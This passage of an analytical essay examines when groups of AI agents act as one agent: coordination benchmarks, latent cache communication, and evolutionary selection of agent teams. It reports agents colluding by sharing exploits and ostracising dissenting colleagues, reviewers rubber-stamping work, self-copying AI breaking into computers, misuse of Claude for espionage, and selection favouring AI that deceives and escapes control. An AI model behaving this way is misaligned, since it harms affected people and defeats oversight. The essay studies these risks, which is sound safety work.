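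Groups did well when the work divided into separate parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were instead short sequences of steps, such as looking up the recipe for a wall, moving six blocks into place and crafting it. A group would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The group's messages used up a budget that the single agent used for the task.

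Kim and colleagues found that adding agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they used to check it. They call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model would pass the threshold on more of these tasks.

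The averages over all six sets of tasks show what contact costs and what it corrects:

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns of reasoning per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Similarity of members' outputs | – | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| "Error amplification" | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

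Agents that had no contact with each other produced outputs almost as similar as those of agents that debated. Some of that similarity comes from working on the same task, but the result is further evidence that preventing copies of a model from communicating does not make them think differently.

The error amplification figures in the last row are easy to misread. Google Research's summary of the work, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. In the longer version, it is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause. That makes the 17.2 for independent groups hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues also report that these groups had no coordination failures. Independent groups failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and the single agent on 53.4 per cent, so the groups failed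 1.18 times as often, not 17 times.

Contradictions are relevant to whether a group acts as one agent because, on List and Pettit's account, an agent needs reasonably consistent beliefs. Kim and colleagues looked for cases in which an agent asserted and denied the same thing, or drew a conclusion that violated its own premises. The rate was 16.8 per cent in independent groups, 11.5 per cent in decentralised ones and 9.1 per cent in centralised ones. But nobody compared the independent agents' outputs before combining them, so their higher rate may be partly due to the lack of editing.

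Success rates can show whether a structure suits a task, but they are poor evidence of whether a group acts as one agent. The financial groups whose agents had no contact did 57 per cent better than a single agent, about 70 per cent of the gain from having a coordinator. In Minecraft, a coordinator may well have turned its group into a single decision-maker, but the group did half as well as one agent working alone. To test whether a group acts as one agent, a researcher could halve the value of one kind of result partway through the task and see whether the whole group changed course, as a single agent with the group's goal would.

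### When no member considers the whole

A group can pursue a goal effectively even if none of its members is thinking about the overall result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks in which the business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client in scenarios drawn from real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

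In one scenario, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report in their blog post on the study that a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A group of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

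Groups scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents across the 12 tasks. Other language models graded the consultancy's proposals, but human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups also rated the groups' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this accounted for only about 22 per cent of the gap with Opus 4.1.

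The groups' records suggest that this happened because managers split the job into narrow tasks and left out constraints that applied to the whole. An agent that worked only on financial projections did not ask who would bear the cost. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model, almost always with no explicit safeguards. According to the blog post, no agent in the software teams kept track of the ethical goal for the system as a whole.

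Some consultancy agents objected, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including the objectors. The builder had not closed these channels, so the members' own choices partly determined who communicated with whom. Reviewers in the software teams often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

One could describe such a group as an agent that wants profit and cares little about harm. This description fits the proposals, but not how the same model behaves when it does the whole job. The difference resembles the discursive dilemma, where a group can accept a conclusion that its members would reject. However, every member knew it was working for a client that wanted profit, so the goal didn't come from the group alone.

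The gap also depended heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks but stayed the same on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. By contrast, Shen and colleagues tested 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, hubs, flat groups and random networks, and found that structure made little difference. All of these organisations still divided the work into roles, so the results don't show whether the gap would persist if every member saw the whole task.

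People can also exploit this effect. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other instances of Claude carried out.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Agents usually communicate in text, which loses information. As a language model reads or writes, it stores lists of numbers for each word fragment at each of its layers. The model uses this store, called the key-value cache, to produce the next word. When a planner agent writes "check the login page" to a coder agent, the coder gets those four words but none of the alternatives the planner considered.

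Some systems let one agent hand its cache directly to the next. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a system that places the sender's cache after the cache of the receiver's own instructions and renumbers the positions into one continuous sequence, from which the receiver continues. This works because the model's next words depend only on the accumulated cache, wherever it came from. According to *KVMARK* (2026), the receiver in one such system, LatentMAS, continues as if it had produced the sender's states itself. *KVMARK* also reports that LatentMAS is consistently more accurate than communicating through text on mathematics, common-sense reasoning and coding.

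Two agents can pass a cache unchanged only if they share a model architecture, because another model's numbers would have different shapes and meanings. Different models need a trained translator. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, built one that sends a summary of what the receiver doesn't already know. In early experiments where the two models had read different material, it was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text and gave 23 per cent more exactly correct answers.

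The amount of information agents send each other can vary widely. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, sorts such systems by whether they send word representations, the activity of particular layers or whole caches. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that sends the cache of just one important layer. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that sending only selected states largely preserved performance, so agents may not need most of a full cache.

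If the planner and a coder run on the same model and the coder continues from the planner's full cache, the pair is hard to distinguish from one agent that receives new instructions halfway through its work. Sharing the cache makes the pair more continuous, but it also makes their information redundant, because the coder has everything the planner had. Passing the coders' full caches to the reviewer would be a bad way to brief it, because it would start from the assumptions it is supposed to question.

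Letting agents communicate through caches would also weaken one argument against group agency. Sceptics can say that a builder who records every message can explain what a group did member by member. A cache is also a record, but people can't read it as they would an email, so that explanation would be harder to give.

### What restricting channels gains and costs

The main reason to restrict communication between agents is to keep their judgements independent, but it also makes unwanted joint action harder. Anderson notes that in the July incident, agents used exploits that others had shared and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Without the shared messages, each agent would have had to find its own exploits and its own justification.

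Restricting communication between agents can have little effect on their results when the work divides into independent parts. Anderson cites Anthropic's finding that a coordinated swarm and separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found similar numbers of vulnerabilities with the same amount of processing. Anderson also suggests that coordination would help more in a real attack, where speed matters and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

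In other kinds of work, keeping agents from communicating causes more problems. Two coders that can't talk may both fix the same bug. Agents that share a limited resource may compete for it, as Anthropic's did when they flooded a job system with requests. Isolated agents also can't correct one another. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, groups whose members checked one another's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while groups whose members worked independently made 4.6 per cent more.

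Much of this trade-off concerns timing, which is another reason for members to record their judgements before discussing them. Discussion can correct a mistake in an independent judgement, but the reviewer cannot form an independent view after reading the coders' explanations. The rule has to cover the repository as well as messages, since the reviewer will see a coder's comment that "this part is safe" when it opens the file.

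## Copying and selecting whole groups

A builder can try to improve a team of AI agents by rearranging its communication channels or replacing a member. The builder can also run many versions of the team, copy the ones that do best and delete the rest. This makes the team a unit of selection, which is the third sense of acting as one. Over many rounds, selection can also change how members treat one another, and so affect the team's agency and integration.

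Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, set out what natural selection requires at any level. Applied to teams, the requirements are:

- The teams have to differ. Fifty exact copies give the builder nothing to choose between.
- The differences have to affect how many copies each team leaves.
- New teams have to resemble the team they came from more than they resemble other teams. If the builder overwrites every team's instructions each night from one central file, good teams will have no better descendants than bad ones.

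Selection can act on individual agents within a group or on whole groups. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment on cooperation, the better-scoring half of the agents stayed and newcomers learned from them, so selection acted on individual agents. To select groups, the researchers would have had to run many such populations and copy the most cooperative ones whole.

### Godfrey-Smith's three features

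Some groups reproduce in a fuller sense than others. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes this difference using three features that a group can have to a greater or lesser degree. A human body has a lot of all three, and a herd of buffalo has very little of any. The counterparts for agents in the last column are only analogies.

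| Feature | In animals | Loose counterpart in a team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow bottleneck between generations | A body grows from one fertilised egg | Each new team starts from a one-page template |
| Specialised reproduction | Only eggs and sperm pass on genes | The builder copies only the template, and members' own notes disappear with the team |
| Integration | Organs depend on one another | No member can finish a feature without the others |

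In *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015) explain why the first two features matter. Cells that descend from one cell are close relatives, so they have little to gain by competing with one another. If only a separate line of cells can reproduce the body, body cells that multiply at the others' expense, as cancer cells do, usually pass nothing on to the next generation.

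A template also lets the builder test a new habit on a whole team, because a changed line in the template reaches all four members of a new team at once. If the builder copies the team's full state instead, a habit that one coder has picked up stays with that coder. But a short template loses most of what the team has learned, much as the 300-character notes did in Liu's chains of agents.

Godfrey-Smith's "integration" covers the division of labour, mutual dependence and the boundary around a group. It is broader than the synergy that Riedl measures, and a highly integrated team could still get a low synergy score.

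### Ecological scaffolding

Group reproduction is hard to explain because biologists usually attribute complex abilities to natural selection, but groups that cannot reproduce cannot take part in selection. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that explaining group reproduction by selection therefore assumes what it should explain. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020) propose ecological scaffolding as an answer, in which the surroundings make groups reproduce before the groups have any ability of their own to do so.

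Their model, as Bourrat and colleagues describe it, has few requirements. Bounded patches keep groups of cells apart. Each patch holds limited food, and its cells die when the food runs out. From time to time, some surviving cells disperse and start new groups in empty patches. The more cells a patch has when this happens, the more new groups it can start.

Suppose, for example, that a patch has food for 500 cell divisions and that cells disperse every ten hours. A fast cell divides every hour, so growing to 512 cells in nine hours would take 511 divisions. The food runs out before then, and every cell starves before it can disperse. A slow cell divides every two hours and has become 32 living cells by the tenth hour. If one cell of each kind lands in the same patch, the fast cells outnumber the slow ones sixteen to one after eight hours, and both kinds starve within the next hour.

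Fast-growing cells outcompete slow-growing ones inside any mixed patch, but slow growers do better across the whole set of patches as long as most patches start from a single cell. Slow growth evolves because of where the food is and when the cells disperse, and the cells don't need to be able to cooperate or detect one another.

Rainey also reports a laboratory experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell in which people supplied the scaffold. Each of 60 small wells held a community of two strains of bacteria. The strains were the same except that one glowed red and the other green, and the green strain grew slightly faster. The experimenters wanted to keep the communities yellow, which meant an equal mix of the two strains. Every 48 hours, they discarded the 30 communities furthest from that mix and took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others to start 60 new ones. In a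 comparison group, they chose the 30 survivors at random.

After 35 rounds, green had taken over in the comparison group, while the selected communities were still yellow. Selection on groups can therefore preserve a trait that competition between cells would destroy. But the two strains did nothing to keep the mix equal; the communities stayed yellow because the experimenters kept discarding the ones that strayed. Even a perfectly mixed community typically produces samples that are about five percentage points off by chance.

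A builder could treat software teams in much the same way:

| Bacterial communities | Software teams |
|---|---|
| Separate wells | Separate repositories, with no channel between teams |
| A limited amount of food | A fixed budget of computing time |
| The colour of the whole community | A score for the team's finished product |
| Starting new wells from the best communities | Copying the best teams' templates |
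| Discarding the other half | Deleting the other teams |

The builder has to score each team as a whole. If the builder scored each coder by the number of features it finished, a coder that left its colleague to repair broken tests would score well. A team score also counts the colleague's lost time. The builder also has to keep the teams separate, because a team that can read another team's repository may score well because of the other team's work. Copying the high-scoring team would then spread the wrong habits.

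Training a team together may also adapt its members to one another, which would explain why the *TeamTR* team did worse after the researchers replaced one of its models. But replacing a model might also disrupt a team that had never trained together.

### When a trait outlasts its scaffold

Animals no longer need an external scaffold, such as pond reeds or laboratory plates, to hold their cells together. Biologists call it endogenisation when a trait that evolved because of a scaffold persists after the scaffold has gone. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, used a mathematical model to find out when this happens.

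In the model, each time a cell acts, it uses one unit of food and either divides or leaves for another patch. A cell that leaves survives only if it finds an empty patch. The scaffold is the use of small patches, with 20 units of food instead of 100. "Lifting" the scaffold means making the patches large again, so the population always lives in patches.

In the simpler version, a cell divides with a fixed probability, regardless of what is around it. Each patch size has one best probability, which is higher when there is more food. When the patches shrink, the population evolves towards the new best value, and when they grow again it evolves back.

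In the other version, cells sense whether they are alone. A trait θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a lone cell divides rather than leaves. A cell that has others around it divides with probability 1 − θ. At θ = 0.5, cells behave the same whether or not they are alone. At θ = 1, a lone cell always divides and a cell that has others around it always leaves. The patch then produces one departing cell for every two units of food, one unit for dividing and one for leaving, so 100 units produce 50 departing cells. Cells with θ = 0.5 do worse because a lone cell often leaves and abandons the remaining food.

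| | Cells that ignore one another | Cells that sense one another |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values in large patches | One | Two: θ ≈ 0.41 and θ = 1 |
| Stable values in small patches | One, lower than in large patches | One: θ = 1 |
| After small patches become large again | The trait reverts | θ stays at 1 |

In large patches, a population at 0.41 can't evolve full coordination, because small steps towards it lower the cells' reproductive success. Success is lowest at about 0.66, between the stable values of 0.41 and 1. In small patches this dip disappears, and selection moves the population to 1. When the patches become large again, the dip returns and keeps the population from evolving back to 0.41.

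Doulcier and colleagues derive three conditions for a trait to last:

1. Without the scaffold, both the old behaviour and the new one are stable, so small departures from either die out.
2. With the scaffold, the old behaviour is not stable.
3. The scaffold stays in place until the population has passed the dip, so that selection then pushes it towards the new behaviour and not back to the old one.

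The model in which cells ignore one another fails the first condition. In the other model, when the researchers kept the patches small for an intermediate period, coordination lasted in some runs and disappeared in others because mutations arose at different times. If a trait reverts in a real experiment, the scaffold may have been too brief, or there may have been no dip. The researchers suggest keeping the scaffold in place for longer or trying many settings to find out which.

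A scaffold can work even if it covers only part of the population. In another simulation, patches ranged from 100 units of food down to 2, and cells could move only between patches of similar size. Coordination evolved in patches with fewer than about 39 units. The coordinating cells then spread back into the rich patches and displaced the cells there. Similarly, a habit that a builder develops in a few teams selected as whole groups could spread to teams that are not selected that way, provided it is stable there.

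These results come from very small groups, since a perfectly coordinated patch never holds more than two cells. Relaxing the model's assumptions can produce groups of about four, but the lasting effect tends to disappear as groups grow. Cells in the model also never enter an occupied patch, and the researchers expect that allowing this mixing would make both scaffolding and endogenisation harder.

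It also takes time to find out whether a trait has become independent of its scaffold. Rainey cites a 2020 model of the red and green communities in which cells evolved interactions that corrected the mix, and kept correcting it after the scaffold was gone. Doulcier and colleagues cite the same model as a case where the trait would eventually disappear as new mutants spread. Both can be right, because a trait can keep working for many generations before mutants erode it, so researchers who run only a short test could mistake slow decay for endogenisation.

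### Would good teamwork survive without team scores?

If the builder of the software teams stops selecting, the teams may carry on as before, because frozen models and saved templates don't mutate. This would not be endogenisation in any interesting sense, since no other habits are competing with the current ones. A better test is to go back to copying individual coders by their own scores, pair them at random and let new habits arise.

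Two invented examples give opposite results. In one, coders can switch to a better data format, with the same payoffs as in the earlier shared-goal example. In the other, coders can document their code, which takes time but helps their partner.

| New habit | Neither coder has it | One coder has it | Both coders have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the better format | 1 each | 0 each | 2 each |
| Documenting code | 1 each | 0 for the coder with the habit, 5 for its partner | 3 each |

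Selecting whole teams can establish both habits, the better format and documentation. If the two coders come from one template, changing the template gives them both the new habit at once. The team's total then rises from 2 to 4 with the better format and from 2 to 6 with documentation, so the builder copies the changed team.

After the return to individual scores, documentation dies out, because a coder that skips it scores 5 instead of 3 with a partner that documents, and 1 instead of 0 with one that does not. The new format can survive. If a share x of coders uses it, those coders score 2x on average and the others score 1 − x, so once more than a third of coders have switched, the new format spreads without team-level selection. If the builder stops team-level selection before that point, the old format comes back.

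Removing team-level selection would therefore undo habits that help the team but disadvantage the member who has them, though not habits that benefit each member once enough others share them. To keep the habits that disadvantage individual members, the builder would have to keep selecting teams or find a substitute, such as software that rejects undocumented code.

### Structure that members create

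Ryan and colleagues offer a rival account, in which selection on individuals can create the group structure without an external scaffold. They agree with Rainey that selection on groups cannot explain how groups first became units of selection. But they argue that individuals can have traits that change whom they interact with, or what they gain from interacting. Selection can favour such a trait together with the cooperation it makes worthwhile. They call this social niche construction.

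For example, some cells stay attached after dividing while others drift apart. An attached cell's neighbours are close relatives, so if it tends to help, they probably do too. Attachment and helping can then spread together, because each makes the other more useful. *Evolutionary Connectionism* mentions other traits that affect who meets whom, such as how far a plant's seeds travel.

The documentation example shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose a coder's partner has the same habit as the coder with probability α and is otherwise a random coder from the pool. When few coders write documentation, those that do average about 3α and the others about 1, so documentation can spread only if α is above one third. When nearly everyone documents, a coder that stops averages 5 − 4α, compared with 3 for the rest, so documentation is safe only if α is above one half. Starting both coders from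 the same template sets α to 1.

Coders could also raise α by, for example, agreeing to work only with partners whose earlier code is well documented. If the builder let coders choose their partners and copied the best individual scorers, choosiness and documentation might spread together. But a slight preference that raised α from 0 to 0.1 would not be enough for this to happen. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that in conflicts of this form, small changes in who meets whom may not increase cooperation at first. They suggest that cells could get past this difficulty because even if only a few stayed attached, those few would immediately be surrounded by relatives.

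Bourrat and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible. Cells might leave waste around the edge of their food, become trapped by it and create the patches that later act as a scaffold, although the researchers have not yet modelled this formally. AI agents can also build structure that nobody gave them, as the agents at OpenAI did when they set up their own message board in July 2026. However, nobody was copying the groups with the best message boards, so the incident doesn't show that selection favours such structure.

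### Humans and firms as parts of the unit

Rainey extends scaffolding to people and AI. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. Each person and their device would form a pair, and these pairs would vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although the devices could not reproduce by themselves. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people more dependent on their devices, until the pairing no longer needed the law.

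This process would be slow because human generations take decades. It would also fail if the devices all received the same updates. A child's device would then resemble everyone else's as much as it resembled the parents', and selection would have few inherited differences to act on. The law would have to protect what each family's device had learned against changes by the companies that make the models.

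Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), describes a possibility closer to the software team. Firms compete, but they rarely produce new firms that resemble them. If a firm's routines, training materials and ways of making decisions were all in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Competition could then favour the combinations of firm and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and the firms might keep the employees who complied best with the AI's routines. Rainey compares what could happen to humans with what happened to mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria and are now essential but subordinate parts of our cells.

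Rainey calls this analysis speculative, but the route through firms needs no new law, and companies already copy software between sites. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also notes that selection on AI may act through the organisations that develop and deploy it.

Such a combination of a human and an AI could be a unit of selection without having one mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation the two would need to become a single cognitive individual.

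### Evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried about AI that evolves in its own right. Their paper "Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution", published in *PNAS* in April 2026, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which evolution is outside human control. Copying the best software teams and deleting the rest is a form of breeding.

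Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises why three researchers think AI is different. They argue that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which also makes it better at deceiving people and escaping control. If people control AI reproduction imperfectly, selection will strongly favour AI that evades that control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control of reproduction. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, also proposes treating variants of a model as genetic material.

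The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but that the paper overstates how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour and can miss rare failures. For example, a software team that does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 test tasks without a disaster. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers.

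These experiments do little to weaken Boudry's argument about how close the danger is. They show that AI systems can make copies, but evolution also requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and compete over many generations. Müller and colleagues say that the copying is not yet a result of evolution. Their stronger argument is that the threat is serious enough to justify precautions before anyone knows when it will arrive.

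The evolving unit could be a group, though none of this requires it to be. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, recommend assessing the whole system of agents around a model for its capacity to evolve. A builder can select software teams for a hundred generations without changing the model, because the inherited differences are in the templates. Tests of the model alone would miss these differences.

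### Where the analogy with biology fails

Evolution can't plan, so it needs a scaffold to get past a dip in reproductive success. A builder can plan, and can switch both coders to the new data format in one edit, so the team never goes through a stage where their formats don't match. It still matters whether the new habit is stable, because members may change it later if they rewrite their own instructions or compete with one another.

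Builders can also move members between groups. A builder who likes one team's reviewer can put copies of it in ten other teams. This is often sensible, but it means that both the reviewer and the team are units of selection, and that a new team may inherit traits from several earlier teams.

Agents can also pass on what they learn. If a coder discovers that the payment tests must run one at a time, the builder can add this to the template the same day, without waiting for a random mutation to produce the same change. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, and expects this to speed up their evolution. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* likens the retraining of AI models to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

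Natural selection depends on how many descendants an organism actually leaves. A builder can look ahead and keep a low-scoring team because it will suit next month's project, or delete a high-scoring team that cheated. If an automatic process copies teams by score alone, nobody makes those judgments, and the comparison with natural selection fits better.

Finally, cells multiply inside their group, which is why green bacteria crowded out red ones in each well. Coders in an ordinary team don't multiply, so the builder doesn't have to suppress this kind of competition. But if members could spend the team's budget on copies of themselves, a coder that made many copies could take over its team, even if the team finished fewer features as a result.
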